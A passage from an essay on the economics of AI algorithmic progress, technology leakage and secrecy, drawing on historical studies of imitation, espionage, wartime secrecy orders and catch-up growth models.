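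This need not contradict Gundlach and colleagues. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so a comparison that starts there leaves out the biggest change in their table. Progress may have come from one large architectural step, then years of detailed work on data. That later work looks more like the accumulation Hanson described.

Even the overall rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some common assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* looks at three estimates that seem to agree that costs halve every six to eight months. Two concern the cost of training a model and the third the cost of running one, so their agreement does little to reduce the uncertainty. The essay argues that the third is right, but attributes most of that decline to distillation, in which developers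 train one model on the outputs of another.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers that all use one further improvement, mixture of experts. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale. Compared with ordinary transformers, they are always twice as efficient, so their measured efficiency does not grow. Rising budgets can therefore produce a steady upward trend from one old idea, without any new ones.

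### When a shared idea helps the leader more

If an idea is worth more at larger scale, publishing it may not keep rivals from falling behind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a deliberately extreme model. Capability is usually modeled as A × T, where A is the quality of a developer's algorithms and T is the computing it uses for training. The extreme model instead multiplies T by the smaller of A and T, so better algorithms help only a developer with enough computing to use them.

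Suppose one developer has 20 units of computing, another has 5, and both use published algorithms of quality 10. The larger developer's capability is 200 and the smaller one's is 25, a level gap of eight to one. If someone then publishes algorithms of quality 20, the larger developer rises to 400 while the smaller one stays at 25. The gap doubles to sixteen to one, although nobody kept anything secret. In the usual model, the gap would have been four to one before and after.

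Real algorithms are less extreme than this, but the experiments suggest a similar pattern. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress since 2012 might have raised efficiency only about 20 times at small scales, compared with thousands of times for the largest developers. Small developers may also overlook methods that help only at large scale, because these can look unimpressive in small tests.

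*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another possible reason for the pattern. Developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were looking for methods to suit the ever larger models they were building. If so, researchers with less computing power might find more methods that work at their scale if they looked for them. The advantage of size would then partly reflect what developers have searched for, and it could shrink if budgets stopped growing.

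## How knowledge reaches rivals, and how long secrets last

A rival can learn a leader's methods by reading its articles and patents, taking its products apart, hiring its staff, talking to its suppliers and customers, or spying on it. It can also work them out for itself, which is easier once it knows that someone has succeeded. These routes provide different kinds of knowledge, and a rival that knows exactly what the leader has made may still be unable to make it.

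### How soon rivals find out

*How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), by the economist Edwin Mansfield, reports a survey of 100 American firms on how quickly rivals learn about new technology. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They learned in detail what a new product or process was, and how it worked, within about a year.

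Copying a new product takes time and money. In 1981, Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries, which Mansfield later summarised in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% of what the innovator had spent and took about 70% as long. But for about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of the innovator's cost, and for one in seven it cost at least as much. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years, despite the patents.

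Fourteen of the 48 products had no imitator yet, so the team used the innovators' own estimates for those. The costs also include building a plant and starting production, which a rival would have to pay for even if it knew everything the innovator knew. The 65% figure therefore probably understates how much research an imitator saves.

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed a much wider range of industries. In 85 of 129, the typical respondent said a rival could duplicate an ordinary unpatented product within a year. A major one usually took one to three years. The typical respondent in only three industries thought that duplicating a major unpatented product would take more than five years or couldn't be done in time to matter. For major patented products, the number of industries rose to 17.

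Most respondents also thought that few firms could copy an innovation, usually three to five for a major one and six to ten for an ordinary one. Leaks may therefore help a few close rivals keep up with the leader but help everyone else much less.

An early leak can help a rival more than a detailed one. Suppose a product takes four years to develop. A rival that hears about the project after 15 months, and also needs four years, will finish 15 months behind the leader. A rival that waits for the launch and then copies the product in 70% of the time will finish almost three years behind.

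### What each route carries

Levin and colleagues asked respondents to rate ways of learning about a rival's technology, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Way of learning | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Doing independent research | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Taking the product apart | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Hiring the innovator's research staff | 4.1 | 4.0 |
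| Publications and technical meetings | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Patent documents | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Talking to the innovator's employees | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The averages are close together, which suggests that a leader could not stop most leaks by blocking any one route. But industries differ widely, especially in how much firms learn by hiring each other's staff.

Rivals can learn from a publication what someone has achieved, but it often leaves out what they would need to repeat it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how quickly published work spreads. The most common lag between firms averaged 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer than those Mansfield found, presumably because a firm has to finish and write up its own work before it can cite anyone else's. To get a patent, an inventor also has to describe the invention, which reveals information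 to rivals. In Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, about a quarter of research managers gave this disclosure as their main reason for not patenting a recent invention.

Taking a product apart shows what is in it, but not always how to make it. Chemists can often work out the composition of a new drug cheaply, which is why drug companies depend on patents more than most firms do. Guided missiles and some industrial machines are expensive to duplicate even where patents give little protection, probably because they are so complex. Some electronics firms have sealed components in resin to keep competitors from examining them.

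Employees who change jobs bring skills that they may never have written down. In a 2016 draft of their study of industrial espionage, the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson write that early American industrialists sent agents to Britain to find new machines and skilled workers who could run and maintain them. But one employee usually knows only part of a complicated process, so a rival may have to hire several.

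Engineers also ask each other for help. For *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), Eric von Hippel interviewed managers at 11 American steel minimills, which make steel by melting scrap. At ten of the firms, staff routinely traded know-how with other firms, sometimes including direct competitors. Some trained a competitor's workers for free. An engineer with a problem would call someone he had met at a conference, who would usually help unless the information seemed vital to his own firm. Nobody kept a record of these favors, but anyone who accepted help was expected to return it. A firm with nothing useful to offer would therefore learn little, so such trading can keep the better firms level with one another while the weakest fall behind.

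Suppliers and customers spread know-how too. Equipment makers visited the mills to sell and repair machinery, and quickly told the rest of the industry about any modifications they noticed. Customers asked for tours to check on quality. Still, one mill kept a small improvement in its rolling process secret for several years. It was the only minimill that could roll a certain shape, which earned it an extra $140 a ton at a time when an ordinary ton of steel rod cost about $284 to make. It lost the secret when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting.

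Independent research received the highest average rating, and it does not have to start from nothing. A rival that knows a problem has been solved can risk more money on it and ignore experts who say it is impossible. For example, a Canadian defence laboratory invented the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure, in 1968, despite assurances that the principle could not work. The design remained classified for two years. Eighteen months after the laboratory announced its success in early 1970, the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built such lasers or were trying to.

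The secrecy protected some of the Canadians' ideas better than others. A British laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind them in building the second, more sophisticated version, but apparently neither had thought of the simpler first design. Secrecy may therefore protect an idea for longer when few people would think of it than when several teams are already approaching it.

### Why copying is slow even without secrecy

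Collins studied how the British laboratories had learned to build the laser. He reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already knew how, or had taken on someone from one. One group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

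The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, so cost was not the obstacle. Someone who had built the simpler version before could make another in a few days, but even the inventors did not fully understand the later version, and one researcher had four theories of how it worked that contradicted one another. Collins later reported that nobody succeeded when their only help came from someone who had not built a working laser. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, he went further, recalling that nobody could make the laser work without having spent time in a laboratory that had one.

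Philosophers and sociologists call this kind of know-how tacit knowledge. It is hard to write down, partly because the people who have it may not realise which details matter, so it passes mainly through working with them. Nature's *The trouble with replication* gives the example of Western physicists who took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal goes on vibrating. One detail they needed was how to grease the thread that held the crystal.

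Tacit knowledge helps explain Mansfield's finding that one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to invent. The innovators often had specialised experience that their patents did not reveal. This advantage can fade. By the time Collins wrote, a journal had published unusually detailed instructions for building a TEA laser, including manufacturers' part numbers, and companies had begun to sell finished ones. The laboratory following those instructions still telephoned the people who wrote them to check them. Tacit knowledge can also disappear. According to the Nature editorial, some security analysts think that countries could gradually lose the ability to make nuclear weapons if they stop testing them.

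A follower also needs to understand what it obtains. In a 1990 article, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise useful knowledge from outside, understand it and put it to use. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. Research therefore produces new ideas and also makes other people's ideas easier to use. Mansfield's evidence fits this, since countries that spend heavily on research in an industry tend to be quick to make new products that someone else invented.

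Abramovitz similarly argued that countries need suitable education and institutions to catch up. If research also maintains the ability to copy, a follower that gives up its own research because copying seems cheaper could eventually lose that ability too.

### What spying did for East Germany

A spy can bring back whatever the leader has written down, which might get around these difficulties. A Western trade embargo kept East Germany from buying much advanced technology, so its secret police, the Stasi, recruited informants in Western companies. The Stasi's database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that these informants supplied between 1968 and 1989.

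Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, estimated how much this helped. They matched each item in the database to an industry by its keywords, then tested whether East German industries that received more information gained on their West German counterparts. They measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. A rise of one standard deviation in the flow of information cut the productivity gap by 7.3 percentage points, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022). Without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

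That is a substantial benefit, but East Germany remained far behind. ITIF's *Industrial Espionage Reduced Productivity Gap* (2020) puts West German productivity at that time at 3.6 times East Germany's. Together, the two figures suggest that the ratio would have been about 4.2 without spying, although they come from different versions of the research.

The estimate could be wrong if the Stasi sent its spies mainly into industries that were about to improve anyway. The 2016 draft includes two checks for this. One uses only informants who were already active at the start of the period, and the other uses cases where informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both checks make this problem less likely, but neither rules it out.

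Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality items. The gains were largest in industries that were already close to the West German level, as we would expect if absorptive capacity limits what a follower can use. Electronics is probably the clearest case. East German engineers had obtained and taken apart more than a dozen computers by 1970, including the IBM 360, and in 1973 the state firm Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year. According to the 2016 draft, the gap in electronics would have grown significantly wider without spying, but spying also displaced some of East Germany's ordinary research. This may have offset part of what the country gained from the West.

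### How four famous secrets ended

Secrets have lasted for very different lengths of time, and spying ended only one of these four.

| Secret | Who lacked it | How long | How they got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese porcelain | Europeans | At least 800 years | Experiments in Saxony |
| The Chamberlens' forceps | Other doctors | More than a century | Unclear, possibly a mixture of sales, leaks and independent invention |
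| The American atomic bomb | The Soviet Union | Four years | Its own research and industry, helped by spying |
| Public-key cryptography | Researchers outside secret agencies | Two to six years | Independent discovery |

Chinese potters were making porcelain by the ninth century at the latest, but Europeans could not make the same material until 1708. For much of that time, few Europeans had seen porcelain and hardly anyone tried to make it. Serious attempts began in the sixteenth century. The two men who succeeded, Johann Friedrich Böttger and Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, worked for the ruler of Saxony and had imported pieces to compare with their own. They had no Chinese instructions, and a French missionary's detailed account of the method came a few years too late.

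China's neighbours had learned much sooner. Korean potters were making porcelain centuries before the Saxons, and some who had been captured by Japanese armies helped Japan start making it in the early 1600s. Saxony did not keep the secret for long. It put its factory in a castle at Meissen to guard the method, but by 1719 a factory in Vienna was making porcelain with the help of workers lured from Meissen.

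The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons and doctors in London, devised forceps for difficult births in about 1600. According to later stories, they carried the instrument in a large covered box and blindfolded the mother. Anyone who saw the forceps could probably have copied them, so the secret depended on very few people ever seeing them. One member of the family tried to sell the secret in Paris in 1670 and later seems to have sold some version of it in the Netherlands. By the 1730s, other English doctors were describing forceps in print. Historians are not sure whether those doctors had learned from the family or designed their own.

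The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. The Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, kept most of its staff from learning about one another's work. But some people had to know the design, and one of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed it to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb was largely a copy.

Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet atomic bomb programme one to three years. The historian David Holloway thought it could have produced a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from the West. In 1951 it tested a bomb based on its own scientists' ideas that was lighter and more powerful than its first. Spies such as Klaus Fuchs could not supply uranium or reactors, and a shortage of uranium was one of the main things that held the programme back. Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, even though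 some of its scientists had helped design the American one. Once everyone knew that the bomb worked, materials and money mattered at least as much as the remaining secrets.

Public-key cryptography allows people to exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. Outside GCHQ, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, together with a method equivalent to Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found the equivalent of Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ did not disclose its work until 1997, so it kept its secret for 27 years, but its lead over public researchers lasted no more than six. We should measure how long a secret lasted by counting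 the years until someone else had the knowledge, even if they did not get it from the leader.

### What makes a secret last

Famous secrets are a poor guide to how long secrets usually last, because historians know most about the ones that came out. Some were lost instead, such as the exact recipe for Greek fire, the liquid that Byzantine ships used to burn enemy fleets. Others must have been lost without any record that they existed, and some firms are keeping secrets successfully now.

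Asking firms about all their innovations is fairer, and Cohen and colleagues did this in their 1994 survey of American manufacturers. On average, research managers said that secrecy had effectively protected their competitive advantage for 51% of their new products and 51% of their new processes over the previous three years. The figures for patents were 35% and 23%, and those for getting to market first were 53% and 38%.

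So secrecy often works, at least for a while. But the managers were judging their own success, and "effective" did not have to mean that no rival ever found out. They may also have left out innovations they never seriously tried to keep secret. These caveats help reconcile their answers with Mansfield's finding that details usually leak within about a year. A rival may know how a product works but lack one important setting or material, and the firm may need to stay ahead only until its next product is ready. Japanese managers, by contrast, rated secrecy the least effective of the main methods when the same team asked them the same questions.

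Secrecy seems to work best when customers can buy the product without seeing how the firm made it. American drug companies said secrecy protected 68% of their processes but only 54% of their products. In printing and publishing, it protected 20% of processes. Processes are not easier to protect in every industry, since the averages across all industries were the same for products and processes.

How long a secret lasts also depends on how many people have to know it. A family could guard one pair of forceps, but a steel mill had to trust its production staff, and the bomb's designers had to trust Fuchs. The number of capable rivals working on the same problem probably matters even more. China's secret lasted for centuries while Europeans had little idea where to begin. GCHQ guarded its discovery far more tightly but lost its lead within a few years because university researchers had become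 interested in the same problem. Four cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern fits the survey by Levin and colleagues, whose respondents rarely expected competitors to need more than five years to match a major innovation.

A leader can stay ahead without keeping any one secret indefinitely. If its rivals copy each discovery ten years late, they remain ten years behind for as long as the leader keeps making discoveries. This lag grows only if the leader's later secrets last longer than its earlier ones, or if the rivals become less able to use the knowledge that reaches them.

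## Whether secrecy slows the project that keeps it

A project that hides its discoveries may also cut itself off from other people's. How much it loses depends on whether it tells outsiders nothing, learns nothing from them, or restricts what its own staff tell one another. These kinds of secrecy often occur together. A laboratory that keeps its scientists away from conferences to prevent leaks also keeps them from hearing what others have found. But a project can publish nothing and still read what others publish, as some AI companies now do, and a laboratory closed to outsiders can let its staff talk freely among themselves.

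### Ten projects in one field

Suppose ten equal projects work in the same field, and each makes one improvement a year that all of them could use. If everyone publishes and reads everything, each project gets ten improvements a year. The table shows what happens if one project behaves differently from the other nine.

| What the one project does | Improvements it can use each year | Improvements each of the others can use |
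|---|---|---|
| Publishes and reads | 10 | 10 |
| Reads but does not publish | 10 | 9 |
| Publishes but does not read | 1 | 10 |
| Neither publishes nor reads | 1 | 9 |

A project that withholds its results slows other projects but does not directly change its own speed. Secrecy directly slows the project only when it also stops the project from receiving others' results. If each improvement makes a project 1% more productive, one that reads others' work without publishing its own will be about 10% ahead of the others after ten years, while one that does neither will have fallen to less than half their level.

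Restrictions on what colleagues can tell each other work in the same way. If a large project has ten teams that aren't allowed to talk to each other, and each makes one improvement a year, each team can use only its own improvement and not the other nine, unless a manager notices that the team needs one of them.

In the model, every improvement is assumed to be different, useful to everyone and free to copy. If all ten projects tend to find the same improvements, a project loses little by cutting itself off. It also loses less when it has fewer rivals to learn from. With two equal projects instead of ten, an isolated project would lose half of its improvements instead of nine-tenths.

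Silence also slows a project indirectly, because outsiders can't point out mistakes in work they haven't seen or build on it. Suppose each published improvement leads outsiders to make half an improvement more, on average. If everyone published, the field's ten original improvements a year would become 15, all available to every project. If one of the ten equal projects went silent, it would lose half an improvement, or about 3%. A leader that made five of the ten original improvements would lose 2.5 by going silent, or about 17%. A leader therefore has more to lose from silence than a small project does, at least if it can't do the follow-on work itself.

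A project that keeps its work secret may also find it harder to hire researchers who want a public reputation. Its rivals may stop sharing with it, as the steelmakers von Hippel studied would have done with anyone who took advice and gave none. If the other nine projects stop sharing with the secretive one, it has only its own improvement to use instead of all ten. The same happens to every project if they all copy its policy.

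### When the journals stopped arriving

The First World War cut many scientists off from foreign research. It split the leading scientific countries into the Allies, including Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies, keeping them out of most international conferences for several years. The boycott officially ended in 1926.

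In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) measured the interruption partly from the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on journals as they arrived. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s still about 100. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918.

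Citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations to research from home. Scientists probably hadn't seen the newer papers, because they went on citing the enemy's pre-war research about as much as before. If they had been refusing to cite the enemy out of patriotism, those citations would probably have fallen too.

To find out whether this slowed them down, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had depended on the other camp's best research with fields that had depended on research from home. American biochemists, for example, had relied heavily on work from the Central countries, while American biologists had not. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on the other camp's research also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new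 scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

The war disrupted science in many other ways, but the result held when the researchers allowed for differences between camps and fields, checked whether the affected scientists had died in greater numbers, and repeated the analysis without chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons.

A 30% loss is large, but much smaller than the 90% in the ten-project model. Scientists still had their own camp's work, everything published before the war, and some enemy journals that arrived late. Losing the very best research hurt them most. The loss was at least twice as large for those who had depended on the top 1% of foreign papers as for those who had depended on the top 3%. The more productive half of scientists also lost far more output than the less productive half. A leading project that stopped reading outside research might therefore suffer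 more than an average one, because its staff are best able to use what they would miss.

### Inventions that nobody could mention

From 1940, the US Patent Office could order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret, with up to two years in prison for disobeying. During the Second World War, it issued more than 11,000 of these orders, covering about one in 25 applications, in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all of them at once in November 1945.

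In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this sudden end to study the effects of secrecy. An invention from 1940 might have been secret for years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. He measured follow-on work by how often later patents cited each invention. Compared with other patents of the same type and year, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940.

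The difference was clearest in patents filed three or four years after the original and faded in later ones, so other inventors apparently caught up. Gross concluded that secrecy had deprived the country of a generation of follow-on inventions, but that inventors had not permanently forgotten the ideas.

Longer secrecy made other firms less likely to build on an invention, but had no detectable effect on how often its owner did. This matches the ten-project model, in which secrecy slows other projects first. But firms that had received many secrecy orders in a field were less likely to patent in it again, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and those with no government research contract were affected most. Secrecy probably also kept some products off the market. New chemical terms from secret patents were almost entirely missing from the chemical company Du Pont's 1944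 and 1946 catalogues, but appeared at about the normal rate afterwards.

Not all of these drawbacks apply to a project that chooses secrecy. The orders prevented firms from getting a patent and often from selling the product, while a firm with a trade secret can sell what it makes using that secret. Some firms may also have kept inventing after the war without applying for patents. Gross thought this unlikely to be the main explanation, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones.

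He found that secrecy had no effect on citations to inventions by firms that did research for the government's wartime science office. Those firms could ask permission to show a secret invention to military suppliers and other trusted people. Such controlled sharing may preserve much of the benefit of openness.

Even partial restrictions can slow a field, as the race to sequence the human genome showed. Around 2000, a publicly funded project and a private company, Celera, were both sequencing human DNA. Because they used different methods, each sequenced some genes before the other did, according to NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation*. Celera controlled the use of its data on a gene for up to two years, until the public project sequenced the same gene and anyone could use the sequence freely.

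Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, estimated that Celera's control reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20% to 30%, and that the reduction persisted after the restrictions ended. Celera let people use its data on certain terms, so the data was not completely secret. The estimate is also relative to a scenario in which the genes were public from the start. If Celera had never sequenced them, researchers would have had to wait for the public project. The study shows that restricting access to data slows the field, but it doesn't measure whether Celera itself lost anything.

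### Furnaces and pumping engines

In some industries, competing firms have freely told each other how their equipment is built and how well it works. The economic historian Robert Allen called this "collective invention". His main example was the iron industry of Cleveland, in north-east England, between 1850 and 1875. Ironmasters there spent little on research, but whenever one of them built a taller blast furnace or blew hotter air into it, the others learned how much fuel this had saved and could go slightly further with their own. Furnaces grew from about 50 feet to 80 feet or more, and the industry used less and less fuel per ton of iron.

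Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, found the same practice among the copper and tin mines of Cornwall. The mines needed steam engines to pump out water, but coal had to come by sea from Wales and was expensive. Engineers rated an engine by its duty, the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot with one bushel of coal. In 1772 John Smeaton built an engine with a duty of about 9.5 million, after testing each part of the existing design one at a time on a small model. James Watt's design, which condensed the steam in a separate vessel, reached 18 million at first and later 26 million. Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801. Watt's patent kept others from freely improving the design until 1800.

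From about 1810, a mine manager named Joel Lean published a monthly report on the performance of Cornish steam engines. A counter in a locked box recorded each engine's strokes, so owners couldn't exaggerate. Anyone could see which engines did best and look into why. By 1840 the engines' duty, measured in foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal, had risen from around 20 million to around 90 million, or about 5% a year. Engines elsewhere were much less efficient.

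It is hard to say how much of this came from sharing. Engineers were also free to use high-pressure steam by then, and mines in coal districts had less reason to save fuel. Cornish mines also lost unusually little when a neighbour's engine improved, because no mine sold enough copper or tin to affect the price. Firms that compete for the same customers have more to lose from sharing. Still, Bessen and Nuvolari point to growing evidence that innovators have often shared knowledge since at least the nineteenth century, so Cleveland and Cornwall were not isolated cases.

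### What sharing early costs

Openness can slow innovation too. If anyone can copy your half-finished work, you may put less effort into it. Everyone may also copy an early success and stop looking for something better, as the fully connected groups did in Derex and Boyd's virus experiment.

A contest on TopCoder, an online platform for competitive programmers, tested this directly. The organisers randomly divided 733 programmers into three groups and gave them two weeks to write a program that analysed a large set of genetic sequences quickly and accurately. In one group, nobody could see anyone else's code. In another, everyone could read each program as soon as its author submitted it, and half the prize money went to people whose work the winners said they had used. The last group worked privately for a week and then shared everything. Each group had the same total prize money.

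| | Private throughout | Private, then shared | Shared throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Sharing reduced effort. Fewer people took part, and those who did reported working 10 hours on average, compared with 14 in the private group. They also tried fewer approaches, partly because they submitted fewer programs. Yet the sharing group produced the best program by a wide margin. Nearly all its active members looked at other people's code, about 34 programs each, and they concentrated on approaches that turned out to work well.

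There was only one group of each kind, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The problem also suited the sharing group, because its members happened to converge on a good approach. Sharing is riskier when the first approach that works can't be improved much.

The private group's variety gives little reason to expect the same from a secret project. The group tried 27 approaches because 46 people were each working alone. A single project that cuts itself off is in the position of one of those people, with only its own ideas and no way to learn which of the others has found something better.

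### Secret projects that were fast

A project can move quickly despite strict secrecy, as the Manhattan Project did. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, and his scientists tested a bomb less than three years later. He wanted each person to know only what their own job required, and most of the workforce had no idea what they were making.

But the project was never cut off from outside knowledge. German chemists had published their discovery of nuclear fission in early 1939, and physicists in several countries published much of the basic science over the following year. In 1941 the British government gave the Americans a secret report concluding that a bomb was feasible, and British scientists later joined the project. Groves also recruited a large share of the physicists who could have contributed from outside. In the ten-project model, a project that had absorbed seven of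 the ten and then sealed itself off would still have seven improvements a year, while the three left outside would share three. The sealed project would advance more slowly than in a fully open field, but still faster than the others.

To get all seven, the project's teams must be able to talk to one another. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, persuaded Groves to allow this among the scientists there. New arrivals attended lectures on everything then known about the bomb, and a weekly colloquium let people from different divisions discuss each other's problems. This openness also informed Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union.

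Elsewhere, the compartments sometimes did harm. The physicist Richard Feynman later described how Los Alamos had to send him to the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to explain that storing too much enriched uranium together could start a chain reaction, especially in water. Staff there did not know this because the Army had not wanted to tell them what the material was for. Meanwhile, a Navy scientist, Philip Abelson, had been developing another way of enriching uranium, but the Navy had little contact with the Army's project. Oppenheimer realised only in 1944 that Abelson's method could supply partly enriched uranium to Oak Ridge and speed up production there. Groves had a plant built within months.

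Feynman also ran a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos who did calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the calculations were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them what they were working on, they finished nine in three months and invented better procedures on their own. Feynman recalled these figures many years later, and the soldiers had more practice by the time they did the later problems, so secrecy probably doesn't account for the whole ninefold difference.

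Money and priority explain a lot of the Manhattan Project's speed. It cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. When copper for electromagnets ran short, it borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury. With these resources, it could enrich uranium in several ways at once and make plutonium as well, so it could carry on when one method ran into trouble. Germany's nuclear project was secret too, but it was small and had low priority, and it never got a reactor working.

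Lockheed's Skunk Works, a secretive division of the American aircraft company, is the other favourite example. In 1943, under the engineer Kelly Johnson, it built a prototype jet fighter in 143 days. Its U-2 spy plane first flew in 1955, about eight months after the government approved it. Johnson kept his teams very small, put the designers next to the workshop, and insisted on few reports and on quick decisions from the customer. Secrecy helped keep inspectors and committees away, which may have sped up the work, but an open project could also have a small team, few reports and a customer who decides quickly.

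Skunk Works also benefited from other people's knowledge. Its 1943 fighter had a British engine. In the 1970s, a paper by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev helped one of its specialists work out how to predict an aircraft's radar reflection. The Soviet Union had allowed Ufimtsev to publish the paper, and the US Air Force had translated it. The prediction method became part of the basis for the first stealth aircraft. Skunk Works was like the project that reads but does not publish, and the Soviet Union was like one of the nine that kept publishing.

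### Which secret projects people hear about

These two examples are famous because they succeeded. Skunk Works also had failures, such as the much less well-known D-21, an unmanned spy plane that flew four missions over China between 1969 and 1971 without bringing back any usable photographs.

The US Navy's A-12 Avenger II stealth bomber was a more expensive failure. In 1988, the Navy gave two companies a $4.8 billion contract to develop it in great secrecy. The project fell far behind schedule, and the government cancelled it in January 1991 before any aircraft had flown. The companies argued in court that the government had already learned a great deal about building stealth aircraft from other secret programmes and had failed to share it with them. The courts never decided whether this was true, because hearing the evidence would have risked revealing military secrets. If the companies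 were right, restrictions meant to keep stealth technology from rivals also kept it from the companies hired to build the bomber.

Suppose that 100 secret projects and 100 open ones attempt something difficult, and that 20 of the secret projects and 40 of the open ones succeed quickly. If the public eventually hears about every success and every open failure, but only one in ten of the secret failures, it will know of 28 secret projects, of which 20 succeeded. Secrecy will then seem to have a success rate of 71%, against 40% for openness, even though it halved the chance of success.

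Governments also tend to reserve their strictest secrecy for projects they consider urgent, and to give those projects the most money and the best people. A fair test would therefore compare secret and open projects with similar budgets, staff and goals. The TopCoder contest comes closest to this. Programmers who kept their code private worked harder, but their best program was worse than the best one from programmers who shared their code.

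Secrecy therefore does not reliably slow a project, but losing access to other people's work does, and so do barriers between colleagues who need each other's results. There is much less evidence that publishing nothing slows a project by itself. A secretive project can probably maintain its pace as long as others keep publishing and it can still hire the people it needs. But its rivals have less reason to publish once they realise that the leader is using their work and giving nothing back.

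## The arithmetic of leads and catching up

A follower can grow as fast as the leader forever without drawing level. How far behind it stays depends on how quickly it copies and how quickly the leader advances. Economists model this with a few short equations, and small changes in the assumptions can turn a stable gap into one that grows forever.

### Closing part of the gap each year

In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) sought to explain how education speeds up the use of new methods. They noted that American farmers with more schooling tended to adopt useful innovations earlier. These farmers could follow the technical journals and tell promising ideas from poor ones. Less educated farmers sensibly waited to see whether a method worked for someone else.

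Their model compares the technology people actually use, A, with the level they would use if new knowledge spread instantly, T. Later economists applied it to countries, with T as the leader's level and A as the follower's. Suppose T grows at a rate g, and the follower closes a fraction f of the gap each year. The follower then improves at the rate

dA/dt = f(T − A)

Dividing by A gives the follower's growth rate, f(T/A − 1). This is high when the follower is far behind and falls as it gains on the leader. Once it has fallen to g, both grow at the same rate and the gap stops closing:

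f(T/A − 1) = g, so A/T = f/(f + g)

If g is 2% and f is 5%, the follower settles at 5/7, or 71%, of the leader's level. The table shows a follower that starts at 20%.

| Year | Follower's level as a share of the leader's | Follower's growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 46% | 5.9% |
| 30 | 65% | 2.7% |
| 50 | 70% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 71% | 2.0% |

Someone who watched only the first ten years might expect the follower to catch up within about twenty more. Rapid catch-up growth is therefore weak evidence that a follower will catch up completely.

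The follower stays behind because it only copies. In Benhabib and Spiegel's *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (2002), followers also invent. If a follower's inventions add i to its growth rate, its long-run level becomes f/(f + g − i) of the leader's. With i at 1% and the other numbers unchanged, that is 83%. A follower that invents as fast as the leader eventually catches up, and one that invents faster overtakes it.

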